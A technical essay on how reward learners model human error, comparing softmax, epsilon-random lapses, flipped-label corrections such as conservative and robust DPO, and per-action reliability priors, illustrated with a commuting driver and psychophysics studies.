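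Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour must depend somewhat on the stakes in any continuous model, meaning one where small changes in reward cause only small changes in behaviour. Suppose that multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changed behaviour. Any reward could then be shrunk towards zero without changing behaviour, so by continuity every reward would produce the same behaviour as a reward of zero. The epsilon-random model avoids this only because it is discontinuous. With ε = 0.1, the driver takes the ring road on 5% of evenings when it is one second slower and on 95% when it is one second faster, which is hard to believe of a person. But the proof only requires errors to depend on the stakes near indifference. Softmax mixed with a few random choices also meets that requirement, so the result does not show how often people make very costly errors.

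### When a wrong noise model does no harm

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how far a demonstrator can depart from the learner's model before the inferred reward goes wrong. Their learner is given the demonstrator's true action probabilities in every state and finds a reward that would produce them under its own model. The weaker of their two standards for the result requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true one, where a policy is a rule for acting in every state. The stronger standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

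A softmax learner meets the weaker standard if and only if the demonstrator takes every action with positive probability and takes the best actions most often. The reason is that the learner turns frequencies into value gaps:

inferred gap of action a = log(P(most frequent action) / P(a)) / β

The learner always assigns the highest value to the most frequent action, and if the reward is unrestricted, some reward will fit any set of gaps between the inferred values. The learner therefore identifies the best action correctly if the demonstrator takes it most often, however the frequency of errors varies with their size. Suppose a driver takes the ring road, which is best, on 50% of evenings, the much worse motorway on 45% and the slightly worse river road on 5%. The learner still ranks the ring road first, although the driver makes the large mistake nine times as often as the small one. It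 ranks the wrong road first if a driver takes a slow old route on most evenings out of habit. It is also wrong if a driver takes two equally good roads at different rates, since it would infer that one is better.

The stronger standard is much harder to meet, because the only departure from softmax that preserves the ranking of all policies is a different β. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a wrong β as a rescaled reward. It bounds the resulting shortfall in the demonstrator's performance, as measured by the learner's model, by a constant times the square of the relative error in β. The shortfall is therefore at most 1% of that constant for a 10% error, and at most 25% for a 50% error. A learner that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no departure under either standard. All the standard models, including softmax, can also fail if the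 learner is even slightly wrong about how heavily the demonstrator discounts the future.

An epsilon-random demonstrator passes the weaker test for any ε strictly between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.1 and three roads, the driver takes the ring road on 93.3% of evenings and each of the others on 3.3%. A softmax learner with β = 1 infers that both other roads are log 28, or about 3.3, minutes slower, when they are actually 2 and 30 minutes slower. The learner still recommends the ring road, but if that road closes, the learner is indifferent between a 12-minute trip and a 40-minute one.

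The reward behind this recommendation can be badly wrong. Suppose the learned reward depends on travel time and views, and both slower roads have a view. The only weights that give both roads a gap of 3.3 are zero for time and −3.3 for views. In a city where the fastest road runs along the sea, a planner using this reward would avoid that road.

### Few data and restricted rewards

Unlimited data about every state is a strong assumption. A real learner may observe a driver at most junctions only once. If the driver is epsilon-random with ε = 0.1 and each junction has three exits, about 1 in 15 recorded turns is an error. A learner that can give every turn its own reward will infer that each error was the best turn at its junction.

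When data are scarce, it is somewhat safer to assume a less reliable demonstrator, which means a lower β. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested four levels of β in gridworlds, which are simple mazes of square cells. With few demonstrations, its method performed best when the assumed β was below the true one. In general, a slight underestimate did less harm than an overestimate.

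Most learners instead pool data across states by restricting the reward to a few features or candidates. Skalse and Abate show that their positive results still hold under such restrictions, but only if some permitted reward reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour exactly. A short list of candidates may not contain such a reward. Suppose the learner considers only "time" and "scenery", and all three roads are open every evening. Under "scenery", the river road and the motorway are each better than the ring road by 1. The driver wants to save time but is epsilon-random with ε = 0.2, and so takes the ring road on 87% of evenings.

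Under softmax with β = 1, each trip on the ring road multiplies the odds for "time" by 5.7, each trip on the river road divides them by 3.5, and each trip on the motorway divides them by about 5 trillion. The motorway trips are rare but outweigh all the rest, so the odds for "time" fall by a factor of about 1.7 per evening on average, and more data make the learner more certain of the wrong reward. This happens whenever ε is above about 15%, the level at which the demonstrator takes the motorway on roughly one evening in twenty. Even with unlimited data, a softmax learner therefore avoids being misled by rare large mistakes only if its reward is flexible enough to account for them.

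### Small errors in the model, large errors in the reward

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan ask how the error in the inferred reward depends on the error in the human model. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an action's true probability to its assumed probability, averaged over the demonstrator's actions.

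Their first result is that, for any task with continuous actions and any data set, a demonstrator can be arbitrarily close to the learner's model and still cause a squared error in the inferred reward of more than half the largest possible value. In their example, actions and the reward parameter θ both lie between 0 and 1. A low θ favours actions near 0 and a high θ favours actions near 1. The learner observes a single action at 1 and infers that θ is about 1. In fact θ is near 0, and the demonstrator greatly overvalues a tiny window of actions around 1. Narrowing the window brings the demonstrator closer to the learner's softmax model without changing what the learner infers.

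Hong and colleagues consider this case contrived because the window lies exactly where the observed action fell. But it is fairly close to the problem of rare disasters, in which the demonstrator almost always follows softmax and has a tiny chance of taking one of the worst actions, and the learner happens to see that action.

Their second result is more encouraging. If both the true and the assumed behaviour are strongly log-concave with constant c, then

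expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

Strong log-concavity means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downward everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Roughly, an action that becomes less likely as a parameter rises cannot become more likely again as it rises further. Hong and colleagues give a simple maze where this fails, because moving up is optimal for low and high values of the parameter but not for values in between.

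Constant-rate errors also violate the condition. As the value gap grows, the logarithm of their probability falls and then levels off at log(ε/2), so the curve is not concave. Even if the condition held, the KL divergence would not be small. If a driver follows softmax except for 2% random choices between two roads, then at a gap of 30 the driver differs from the softmax model on only 1% of choices, but the divergence is 0.24. At a gap of 300 it is 2.9. The bound is also an average over possible data sets, so it gives little assurance to a learner whose one data set contains the disaster.

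The experiments support the optimistic result for ordinary biases. In gridworlds, Hong and colleagues simulated demonstrators who underestimated the chance of slipping or undervalued later rewards. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, they also imitated the play of ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The reward error shrank steadily as the learner's model came closer to the demonstrator's behaviour, and no small model error produced a large reward error. But these biases are persistent, and the experiments did not include rare disasters by otherwise competent demonstrators.

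In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) reject the ordinary distance between parameters, which both results use to measure reward error. By that measure, a reward can be far from its double, although both favour the same policies, and a tiny reward is close to its negative, although they favour opposite policies. Skalse and Abate's measure is 0 when two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. By this measure, no continuous behavioural model can guarantee an error below 1, however small the change in the demonstrator's behaviour.

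The proof depends on demonstrators who are nearly indifferent. Under softmax with β = 1, a driver who prefers the ring road by 0.01 takes it on 50.25% of evenings, and one who prefers the river road by 0.01 takes the ring road on 49.75%. Changing the first driver's frequency by half a percentage point therefore makes it match the second's. Excluding tiny rewards does not rule out such drivers, because a driver can also be nearly indifferent under a large reward that consists almost entirely of bonuses canceled by later penalties.

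The theorem seriously limits guarantees that must hold for every possible reward, but it is a weaker objection to softmax for a driver with clear preferences. If the driver takes the ring road on 90% of evenings, a change of a few percentage points will not make another road the most frequent, and a softmax learner with enough data and a flexible reward will still recommend the ring road. The theorem also does not favour heavier tails, since it applies equally to Cauchy noise and to softmax mixed with random choices.

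### Giving some actions no probability at all

Softmax gives every action some probability, which can become a problem when there are many bad ones. With β = 1, a thousand actions that are each worse than the best by 5 leave the best action a probability of only 13%. Lee and colleagues therefore replace the usual entropy with Tsallis entropy, which here is half the expected value of 1 − π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. Maximising it leads to the sparsemax policy:

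π(a|s) = max(Q(s, a)/α − τ, 0)

The threshold τ makes the probabilities add up to one, and α controls how widely they spread. Any action whose scaled value falls below the threshold gets a probability of exactly zero. Lee and colleagues report better results than existing imitation methods on four simulated control tasks. The policy suits experts who have several good ways to do a task and never use bad ones.

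Sparsemax makes errors rarer as they grow and rules out those above a certain size. For two options, the probability of the worse one is (1 − Δ/α)/2 until the gap Δ reaches α, and zero after that. With α = 3, the driver takes the river road instead of the ring road on 17% of evenings but never takes the motorway. If a Bayesian learner used this formula as its likelihood, one motorway trip would reduce the probability of "time" to zero, and no number of later trips on the ring road could restore it. The motorway is possible only if α exceeds 30, but the model then predicts the river road on more than 46% of evenings. Lee and colleagues' algorithm avoids infinite penalties because it does not compute a likelihood. It trains a second network to distinguish the demonstrator's actions from the learner's, and rewards the learner when that network mistakes its actions for the demonstrator's.

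### Is the shape of the noise a crutch?

Critics can accept that graded errors contain information about the strength of preferences and still object to extracting it from an assumed noise distribution, because the distribution then supplies an answer that the choices alone do not. With one error in 1,000, the inferred penalty for a hazard was 6.9 minutes under softmax and 318 minutes under Cauchy noise. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) argues more generally that choices reveal nothing about preferences without assumptions about the noise, and can appear to reveal anything with suitable assumptions. Nobody can check these assumptions directly, because nobody observes the values that people perceive.

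This objection applies even to the direction of a preference. Suppose the ring road looks better to a driver by 1 on 60% of evenings, and the river road looks better by 4 on the other 40%. The driver usually takes the ring road but values the river road more by 1 on average. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also cite a case from economics in which two assumptions about the noise, applied to the same data, supported different theories of how people choose under risk.

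One reply is that inferring which option a person prefers requires a much weaker assumption than a full noise distribution. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) shows that symmetric noise is enough, because if errors in the two directions are equally likely, people choose the option they prefer at least half the time. Softmax and probit both satisfy this condition, so for a choice between two options they agree on which is better and differ only on how much better it is.

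Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reply with a different kind of data, response times. People usually decide faster when one option is clearly better. If the driver really valued the river road more, as in the example above, they would choose it quickly on the evenings when it looked better by 4. Let p be the share of choices that go to option x, and let F(x)(t) and F(y)(t) be the shares of x-choices and y-choices made within time t. If

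F(y)(t) ≤ (p / (1 − p)) · F(x)(t) for every t

then x is worth at least as much as y, whatever the distribution of the noise. Response times are less helpful with absent-minded errors. A driver on autopilot may turn onto the motorway without hesitating, and this method would treat the quick choice as a sign of a strong preference.

The learner can also measure the strength of a preference without using errors, by asking about risks. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proves that even noiseless comparisons can identify a reward with the right optimal policies, if people judge decisions by their quality rather than their outcomes. In its example, such a person would approve of the gamble when the prize is worth 11 and disapprove when it is worth 9, whatever the outcome. The same approach could measure how bad a catastrophe is without anyone having to experience it. A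 driver who weighs risks by their expected harm, and who won't accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of driving into a flood to save five minutes, must value avoiding the flood at 5,000 minutes or more.

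## The view that people err at a constant rate

A driver who misjudges the traffic has at least compared the roads, so the misjudgement is unlikely to hide a loss of thirty minutes. A driver who is absorbed in the radio may not compare them at all. The size of the loss then cannot affect the choice, and an error that costs thirty minutes is as likely as one that costs two. To allow for both kinds of driver, a learner can mix softmax with a fixed share ε of random choices among the k available actions:

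P(a | s, R) = (1 − ε) · exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)) + ε / k

The softmax part keeps the graded errors that show how strong a preference is. The ε part gives every action a probability of at least ε/k.

### One blink on an easy trial

Much of the evidence for the mixture comes from vision research. Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, consider experiments in which an observer must pick which of two presentations contained a faint stimulus. The strength of the stimulus, x, plays the role of the value gap. The observer's chance of a correct answer is

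ψ(x) = 0.5 + (0.5 − λ) · F(x)

F rises from 0 to 1 as the stimulus gets stronger, and 0.5 is the success rate of pure guessing. The lapse rate λ is the error rate that remains no matter how strong the stimulus is. If the observer guesses at random on a fraction ε of trials, half of those guesses are wrong, so λ = ε/2.

In their example, an observer has completed all but the last of 300 trials, split into six blocks of 50. The last block uses the strongest stimulus, and the observer has answered its first 49 trials correctly. The fitted curve has a slope of 1.045, which measures the observer's apparent sensitivity and corresponds to β in the softmax model. On the final trial the observer blinks, has to guess, and guesses wrong. If the analyst assumes that λ is 0, this one error nearly halves the fitted slope, to 0.560. If the analyst lets λ take any value from 0 to 0.06, the best fit has λ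 = 0.014 and a slope of 1.062, almost the same as before the blink.

The log-likelihood explains the drop. A block of n trials with a share y of correct answers contributes

n · y · log ψ(x) + n · (1 − y) · log(1 − ψ(x))

While every answer in the block is correct, the second term is zero, so predicting near-perfect performance is not penalized. After the blink, the second term is the logarithm of the predicted error probability, which is about 1 in 300 trillion under the original curve. With λ fixed at 0, only a shallower curve can make the error more probable. The new curve raises its probability to about 1 in 500 but fits worse elsewhere. With λ = 0.014, the error has a probability of 1.4% and the curve can stay steep.

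Wichmann and Hill concede that the example might look exaggerated, because the last stimulus is much stronger than the others. They therefore simulated 672,000 experiments with true lapse rates between 0 and 5%. Fixing λ at 0 made the estimated slopes up to 30% too low, and the bias was worst when the experiment included trials on which the observer should succeed more than 95% of the time. More data did not reduce the bias. With 960 trials, the true value often lay outside the 95% confidence interval, because the interval had narrowed around the wrong number. These easy trials are also especially informative about the curve, so avoiding them is not a good solution. When λ was free to vary, the estimates were "essentially unbiased" from 480 trials upwards.

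Prins (2012), in *The psychometric function*, repeated the simulations and confirmed that ignoring lapses causes significant bias, but could not reproduce the claim that a free lapse rate removes it. Estimates of both the slope and the threshold (the stimulus strength needed for a given level of performance) remained biased. Prins reports in *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate* that the bias was especially bad when an adaptive method chose each stimulus based on earlier answers, and that freeing the lapse rate could even make it worse. Both sides therefore agree that a learner should not assume zero lapses, but disagree about whether ordinary data contain enough information to estimate the lapse rate.

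### Careless answers about video clips

Christiano and colleagues applied the same idea to reward learning by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. They reasoned that human raters have a constant probability of making an error, which does not fall to zero as the difference in reward becomes extreme. This is plausible for their raters, contractors who compared hundreds or thousands of pairs of short clips and spent an average of three to five seconds on each pair. But 10% is a round number, not a measured error rate.

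Half of the random answers are wrong, so the model's error rate never falls below 5%. Christiano and colleagues collected 700 comparisons for each of their simulated robotics tasks. Under the model, about 35 of those answers would be wrong even if every comparison were obvious. The penalty for one wrong answer is at most log 20, or 3.0, however large the gap.

The protection is weaker when there are many possible actions, because the random choices are spread over all of them. The largest possible penalty is log(k/ε), which for ε = 0.1 is 3.0 with two actions but 9.2 with a thousand. The mixture also treats lapses as independent, so a driver who daydreams through three junctions incurs three penalties for one lapse.

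### Three corrections for flipped labels

With only two options, answering at random with probability ε is equivalent to flipping the label with probability f = ε/2. At least three training objectives use such a flip rate, and they treat large errors very differently.

Let z be the model's score for the recorded choice minus its score for the alternative, in units where β = 1, so z is negative when the alternative scores higher. Let σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) be the softmax probability of the recorded choice, and let L(z) = −log σ(z) be the ordinary penalty.

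In *Binary Regression Models for Contaminated Data* (1988), Copas proposed a model in which a small number of yes-or-no responses are wrong in the record. As Luo and colleagues write it, the penalty is

Copas: −log((1 − f) · σ(z) + f · σ(−z))

This is exactly the mixture of softmax and random choice. Copas also noted that outlier-resistant fits give larger coefficients than ordinary maximum likelihood, as we would expect if outliers pull β towards zero.

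Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses label smoothing. It treats each label as if it were partly its own reverse:

Conservative DPO: (1 − f) · L(z) + f · L(−z)

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive the conservative penalty from the Copas penalty. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so the conservative penalty is always at least as large as the Copas penalty. At z = −10 with f = 0.05, the conservative penalty is 9.5 and the Copas penalty is 3.0.

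Chowdhury and colleagues propose robust DPO, or rDPO, instead:

Robust DPO: ((1 − f) · L(z) − f · L(−z)) / (1 − 2f)

They chose this form so that the flips cancel on average. Let z now be the model's rating in favour of the true preference. The label is correct with probability 1 − f and reversed with probability f, so the expected penalty is

((1 − f)² − f²) · L(z) / (1 − 2f) + (f(1 − f) − f(1 − f)) · L(−z) / (1 − 2f) = L(z)

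This is the penalty that the correct label would have given.

Because L(−z) = L(z) + z, both DPO variants reduce to the ordinary penalty plus a straight line:

Conservative DPO = L(z) + f · z

Robust DPO = L(z) − f · z / (1 − 2f)

The straight line changes a comparison's influence by the same amount however extreme the comparison is, so a badly wrong label keeps most of its influence under conservative DPO and gains some under robust DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that robust DPO moves the model further in the wrong direction than plain DPO on every flipped pair. They argue that the model still moves faster in the right direction on average, because most labels are correct.

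We can see the effect of assuming a constant error rate in the driver who made 24 errors in 200 choices with a gap of 1, then one disastrous error. The next table gives the fitted β for this driver if the learner assumes a flip rate of 1% (equivalent to ε = 0.02).

| Penalty | Before the disaster | After one error at gap 10 | After one error at gap 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 1.99 | 1.59 | 0.011 |
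| Conservative DPO | 1.92 | 1.54 | 0.011 |
| Robust DPO | 2.07 | 1.64 | 0.012 |
| Copas | 2.07 | 2.07 | 2.07 |

Only the Copas likelihood stops the large error from dominating. Before the disaster, robust DPO and Copas agree exactly, because all 200 choices have the same gap and correcting the average is enough. They differ when one error has a much larger gap than the rest.

If the flip rate is right, the Copas penalty is the exact negative log-likelihood of the data, and with enough data its minimum is at the true reward. Chowdhury and colleagues object that the penalty is biased, since its expected value under flipped labels differs from that of the ordinary penalty under correct labels. The expected values do differ, but this does not make the inferred reward wrong.

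A better argument for the two DPO variants is that they are easier to optimise. They add a linear term to the softmax loss, which does not change its curvature, so when the reward is a weighted sum of features they have a single minimum, as plain softmax does. The Copas penalty can have several minima, and the result then depends on where the learner starts.

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2f)² times as much data as DPO would need with correct labels, where f is the flip rate. That is 1.2 times as much data at a flip rate of 5% and 25 times as much at 40%. But the proof assumes a limit on the size of the model's reward differences, and the error bound grows roughly exponentially with that limit. If differences can be as large as 10, the main term of the bound is about 5,500 times looser than if they are all close to zero. The guarantee is therefore weakest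 for rare large errors.

Conservative DPO stops a learner from inferring enormous gaps just because all the labels agree. With f = 0.05, the penalty for a comparison is lowest at z = log(0.95/0.05) = 2.9, even if every label favours the same option. This can limit overfitting, but it works poorly for hazards. If all of a thousand drivers avoided a flooded road, the learner would infer that the flooded road was only 2.9 minutes worse than the alternative.

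### Where epsilon comes from

Christiano and colleagues fixed ε in advance. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the learner knows the flip rate. In practice, they tune it by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. Another option is to estimate the rate along with the other parameters, under a prior that keeps it small. Wichmann and Hill give equal weight to all lapse rates from 0 to 0.06 and none to higher ones. Treutwein and Strasburger, in *Fitting the psychometric function*, put a prior on each of the curve's four parameters: threshold, slope, guessing rate and lapse rate.

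Estimation is difficult because ε and β have similar effects on close choices. *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* describes a 1998 result by Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton that mistakes in the record, if unrelated to the options, shrink the apparent effect of every feature in proportion to the sum of the two error rates. Here that sum is ε, so a small increase in the gap changes the observed choices by only 1 − ε times as much as it would without random answers, and a lower β has nearly the same effect.

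For example, a driver with β = 2 and no lapses takes the worse road 37.8% of the time at a gap of 0.25 and 26.9% at a gap of 0.5. For a driver with β = 2.25 and ε = 0.1, the rates are 37.7% and 27.1%. It would take hundreds of thousands of such choices to tell the two drivers apart. At a gap of 5, however, the first driver almost never errs and the second errs 5% of the time. The second driver would have less than a 5% chance of making sixty of these easy choices without an error, so a few dozen of them distinguish the drivers better than many thousands of close choices.

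Palamedes Toolbox's *Oh, that pesky lapse rate*, a guide to software for fitting such curves, demonstrates the problem with 3,000 simulated trials. The simulated observer never lapsed, but even the easiest trials were hard enough to cause errors about 13% of the time. The best joint fit had a lapse rate of 6.6% and a slope of 1.27, although the true slope was 1. Curves with lapse rates of 0, 6.6% and 10% were almost identical over the range of stimuli tested. After 3,000 trials, the range of plausible lapse rates was only slightly narrower than the prior.

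The guide recommends adding "free trials", which are so easy that almost any error must be a lapse. It also suggests estimating a single lapse rate across several conditions, or letting each person's estimate draw on those of other people. Prins developed an adaptive method that presents very easy stimuli only when they would most reduce uncertainty about the threshold and slope.

The difficulty probably extends to many reward learners. Christiano and colleagues, for instance, trained several reward predictors and asked people about the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. This tends to leave out pairs with an obvious answer, which would reveal ε. A developer could add some obvious pairs, such as a clip of a robot walking and a clip of it lying on its back. This is harder with demonstrations, because the learner can recognise an easy choice only if it already knows a lot about the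 reward. If people are more careful when the stakes are high, the error rate on easy but trivial choices will also be a poor guide to the rate on dangerous ones.

Almost any positive ε is enough to protect β from a single large error. In the example above, even ε = 0.000001 would leave β at 1.99 after the error with a gap of 10. The value of ε matters more if lapses are frequent and many of them fall on moderately easy choices. Wichmann and Hill found that a fixed λ gave acceptable estimates only if it was within about 0.01 of the true rate. Their fitted λ for a single practised observer varied between 0 and 0.05, so no fixed value would have worked throughout.

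Inferring how bad a rare hazard is requires far more precision. When one driver in 1,000 drove into the flood, raising ε from 0.0019 to 0.002 changed the estimated gap from 9.9 minutes to infinity. In terms of λ, that is a change of 0.00005, which is 200 times smaller than the tolerance that Wichmann and Hill found. They also warn that the fitted λ is usually a poor estimate of the true lapse rate, since lapses are rare and only those on easy trials are visible. They can accept this because they want the threshold and the slope and treat λ as a nuisance parameter, but a learner estimating how bad a flood is cannot ignore errors in λ.

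### When epsilon is too high

If ε is too high, the learner attributes some misjudgements to lapses and overestimates how precise the demonstrator is when paying attention. For the driver with 24 errors in 200 choices at a gap of 1, the fitted β is 1.99 with ε = 0, 2.47 with ε = 0.1 and 3.66 with ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.24, random choices account for all 24 errors and β becomes infinite.

Robust DPO is particularly sensitive to this mistake. If the learner assumes a flip rate of 5% but only 4% of labels are wrong, and all comparisons have the same gap, the total penalty is proportional to 91 · L(z) − L(−z), where z is the gap the model infers. The penalty falls without limit as z grows, so no finite gap minimises it. The Copas penalty also favours larger gaps in this case, but it levels off, so even a weak prior can keep the estimate finite.

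Luo and colleagues used simulations to measure how much accuracy is lost by assuming flips when there are none. They defined error as the distance between the inferred and true reward weights, divided by the size of the true weights. With correct labels, the error was 0.16 for plain DPO, 0.24 for conservative DPO, 0.31 for Copas and 0.45 for robust DPO. Robustness to rare large errors therefore reduces accuracy when the data are clean, and the Copas likelihood reduces it more than conservative DPO does.

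A high ε also casts doubt on whether the random choices are mistakes. Wichmann and Hill treat a lapse rate above 6% as a sign that something went wrong in the experiment and that the observer needs encouragement or replacement. Ok and Tserenjigmid, who rank models of choice by how consistent the choices are, find that more frequent trembles make a person less rational only up to a threshold. Beyond it, the person increasingly resembles someone who is indifferent between all the options, and whose choices are therefore perfectly consistent.

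Finally, the mixture limits how much the learner can infer from any single choice. With two options, one choice can multiply the odds between two candidate rewards by at most (2 − ε)/ε, which falls from 99 at ε = 0.02 to 9 at ε = 0.2. This limit stops one absent-minded turn onto the motorway from overturning months of evidence, but it equally limits what the learner can infer when a driver takes the motorway once a year because they really want to see the sea.

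## The view that each action has its own reliability

The mixture of softmax and random choice gives every action the same chance of being a lapse. But a driver may pay full attention on most evenings and almost none on a few, perhaps because of a phone call. If so, the learner could try to identify those evenings. It could then learn from the fine detail of the good actions while largely ignoring the rest. It would also produce a list of suspect actions, which a taxi company could use to look for drivers who take detours to raise the fare.

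### A rationality parameter for every action

Zheng and colleagues built a learner of this kind in 2014. They started from Ramachandran and Amir's softmax likelihood and gave each observed action its own parameter α, between 0 and 1:

P(a | s, α, R) = exp(α Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(α Q(s, b))

When α is 1, this is ordinary softmax with β = 1. When α is 0, all actions are equally probable under every reward, so the observed action carries no information. At values in between, the demonstrator is distracted but still tends to avoid the worst options. In a choice between two options, the action's influence on the inferred gap is at most α, so α acts as a reliability weight.

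If the learner could set each α freely, it could excuse every action that disagreed with its current reward. It needs a prior under which most actions are reliable and a few may be very unreliable. Zheng and colleagues could not find a standard distribution between 0 and 1 with this shape, so they wrote

α = exp(−γ²)

and put a Laplace prior on γ, which can be any real number:

p(γ) = (b/2) · exp(−b|γ|)

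The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at γ = 0, where α is 1, and long tails, where α is close to 0. The analyst chooses the scale b. With b = 2, about 5% of actions have an α below 0.1, compared with only about 1 in 7,000 under a Gaussian prior with the same height at zero.

The learner knows neither the reliabilities nor the reward. It estimates them in turn with expectation-maximization (EM), a standard method for models with hidden variables:

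1. Choose a starting reward.
2. For each action, combine the prior on γ with the softmax probability of that action under the current reward. This gives a posterior over γ, and so an expected α.
3. Find a new reward that makes the actions probable, given those posteriors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the reward stops changing.

Step 2 has no exact solution, so Zheng and colleagues approximate it. They write the Laplace distribution as a mixture of infinitely many Gaussians with different variances, then estimate the averages from random samples. Fewer than 80 samples per action were enough on average. For step 3 they use the sampling algorithm from Ramachandran and Amir's original method.

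Suppose the current reward is "time" and b = 2. A trip on the ring road, when the alternative is the river road, has an expected α of 0.79. The absent-minded trip on the motorway, which is worse by 30, has an expected α of 0.02. After nine ring-road trips and one river-road trip, the learner's odds are about 1,100 to 1 for "time" over "scenery", and the motorway trip lowers them to about 23 to 1. Under plain softmax, the same trip moved the odds to a billion to 1 against "time".

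### The error distribution behind the prior

Zheng and colleagues do not say how probable their model makes an error of a given size, but we can derive it from their definitions. Take a choice between two options with value gap Δ. For a known α, the probability of an error is

1 / (1 + exp(αΔ))

The probability of a large error is between 27% and 50% as long as α is below 1/Δ, and it soon becomes negligible as α rises above that. Since α = exp(−γ²), a large error is plausible only if |γ| exceeds about √(ln Δ), and the prior on γ determines how often that happens.

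With a Gaussian prior of variance v, the probability falls roughly as

exp(−(ln Δ) / 2v) = Δ^(−1/(2v))

apart from a factor that changes slowly. This is a power law. When v is 1/2 the exponent is −1, close to the tail of Cauchy noise.

With the Laplace prior, the probability that |γ| exceeds √(ln Δ) is exactly exp(−b√(ln Δ)). About half of such choices are errors, so for large gaps

P(error) ≈ ½ · exp(−b√(ln Δ))

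This tail is heavier than any power law, because √(ln Δ) eventually grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of ln Δ. Unlike the error rate of the epsilon-random model, it falls to zero. The table gives the probability of an error with b = 2 and a Gaussian prior of the same height at zero.

| Noise | Gap 10 | Gap 100 | Gap 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, β = 1 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 10^43 | 1 in 10^434 |
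| Gaussian prior on γ | 0.15% | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 3 billion |
| Cauchy | 3.2% | 0.32% | 0.03% |
| Laplace prior on γ | 3.0% | 0.74% | 0.27% |
| Softmax with epsilon-random choice, ε = 0.02 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Zheng and colleagues call the Gaussian prior "non-robust". It tolerates large mistakes much less well than the Laplace prior, but far better than plain softmax. Krueger and colleagues' Student-t noise is heavy-tailed because its variance also differs between observations.

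The choice of prior strongly affects the estimated penalty for a rare hazard. When one driver in 1,000 drives into the flood, a learner with the Gaussian prior estimates the penalty at 11 minutes, not far above the 6.9 minutes from plain softmax, while one with the Laplace prior estimates it at about 17,000 minutes, or 12 days. Both learners treat this driver as unreliable. Their priors differ on how unreliable drivers can plausibly be, and a single error is not enough evidence to show which prior is right.

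### Grid worlds and taxis

In their first experiment, Zheng and colleagues simulated experts who had to reach an exit on a grid whose squares had randomly chosen costs. The experts followed softmax, with α around 0.9 in 90% of the trajectories and around 0.1 in the other 10%. When one action is better by 10, an expert with α = 0.9 chooses wrongly about once in 8,000 times, and one with α = 0.1 does so 27% of the time. Both the simulation and the learner's model used a single α for each trajectory, so the anomalies were trajectories that were erratic throughout, not single lapses by careful experts.

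They compared their method, which uses a Laplace prior on γ, with a version that uses a Gaussian prior and with ordinary Bayesian IRL, which has no reliability variable. On every grid size they tried, the Laplace version recovered the rewards with the smallest squared error, came closest to the optimal policy and was best at picking out the anomalous trajectories. The Gaussian version came second on these measures, and ordinary Bayesian IRL performed poorly on all of them.

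This is good evidence that a learner should allow reliability to vary when it does vary, but weaker evidence for the Laplace prior specifically. Zheng and colleagues tuned the Laplace prior carefully but fixed the variance of the Gaussian by matching its height at zero, which makes an α of 0.1 very rare. A wider Gaussian would have coped better with data in which a tenth of the trajectories had such an α. The simulated experts also followed the learner's own model, apart from the distribution of α.

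The second experiment used more than 3,000 taxi journeys on about 500 road segments in Shenzhen, China, to learn the hidden cost of each segment to a driver carrying a passenger. Zheng and colleagues arranged the training data so that 10% of the journeys were either by vacant taxis or obvious detours that people had labelled. They then tested how well the learned costs predicted the turns on other journeys with passengers. With the Laplace prior, the negative log-likelihood was concentrated around 0.04, or a probability of about 96% per turn, which was clearly better than either alternative. The method was also better at detecting vacant taxis on each of four days. It was not very sensitive to the rate of the Laplace prior, though detection got worse when the rate was high, because a high rate makes low reliabilities rare.

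The drivers of the vacant taxis were looking for passengers, which calls for different routes from delivering one quickly, so they were not making mistakes. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and treat these journeys as anomalous only for their purpose. The experiment therefore shows that the method can set aside people pursuing another goal, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the method handles lapses by people pursuing the right one.

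### Shifting individual comparisons

A similar idea works for comparisons between two answers or video clips. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add a separate shift δ to the reward difference in each comparison. If z is the reward of the recorded winner minus that of the loser, the probability of the recorded answer is

1 / (1 + exp(−(z + δ)))

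A large shift can explain any wrong label. To stop the learner from explaining all of them this way, their method, R3M, adds a penalty of λ|δ|, with λ between 0 and 1. For a given reward, the best shift is

δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − z, 0)

When z is below the threshold log(1/λ − 1), the shift δ raises z + δ to that threshold. Substituting this back into the penalty shows that a comparison has its ordinary softmax influence, capped at λ however wrong the label looks. R3M therefore limits the influence of an extreme error on a single gap without reducing it to zero. *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression* (She and Owen, 2010) proves the corresponding result for ordinary regression, where shifts with this kind of penalty give exactly the Huber estimate.

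For the driver who made 24 errors in 200 choices with a gap of 1, R3M with λ = 0.5 gives a fitted β of 2.61, compared with 1.99 under softmax. The estimate is higher because the cap also reduces the effect of the 24 small errors. If the driver makes one more error, β falls to 2.24 when the gap is 10 and to 0.61 when it is 100. The latter is much better than the 0.011 under softmax, but one large error still changes the estimate a great deal.

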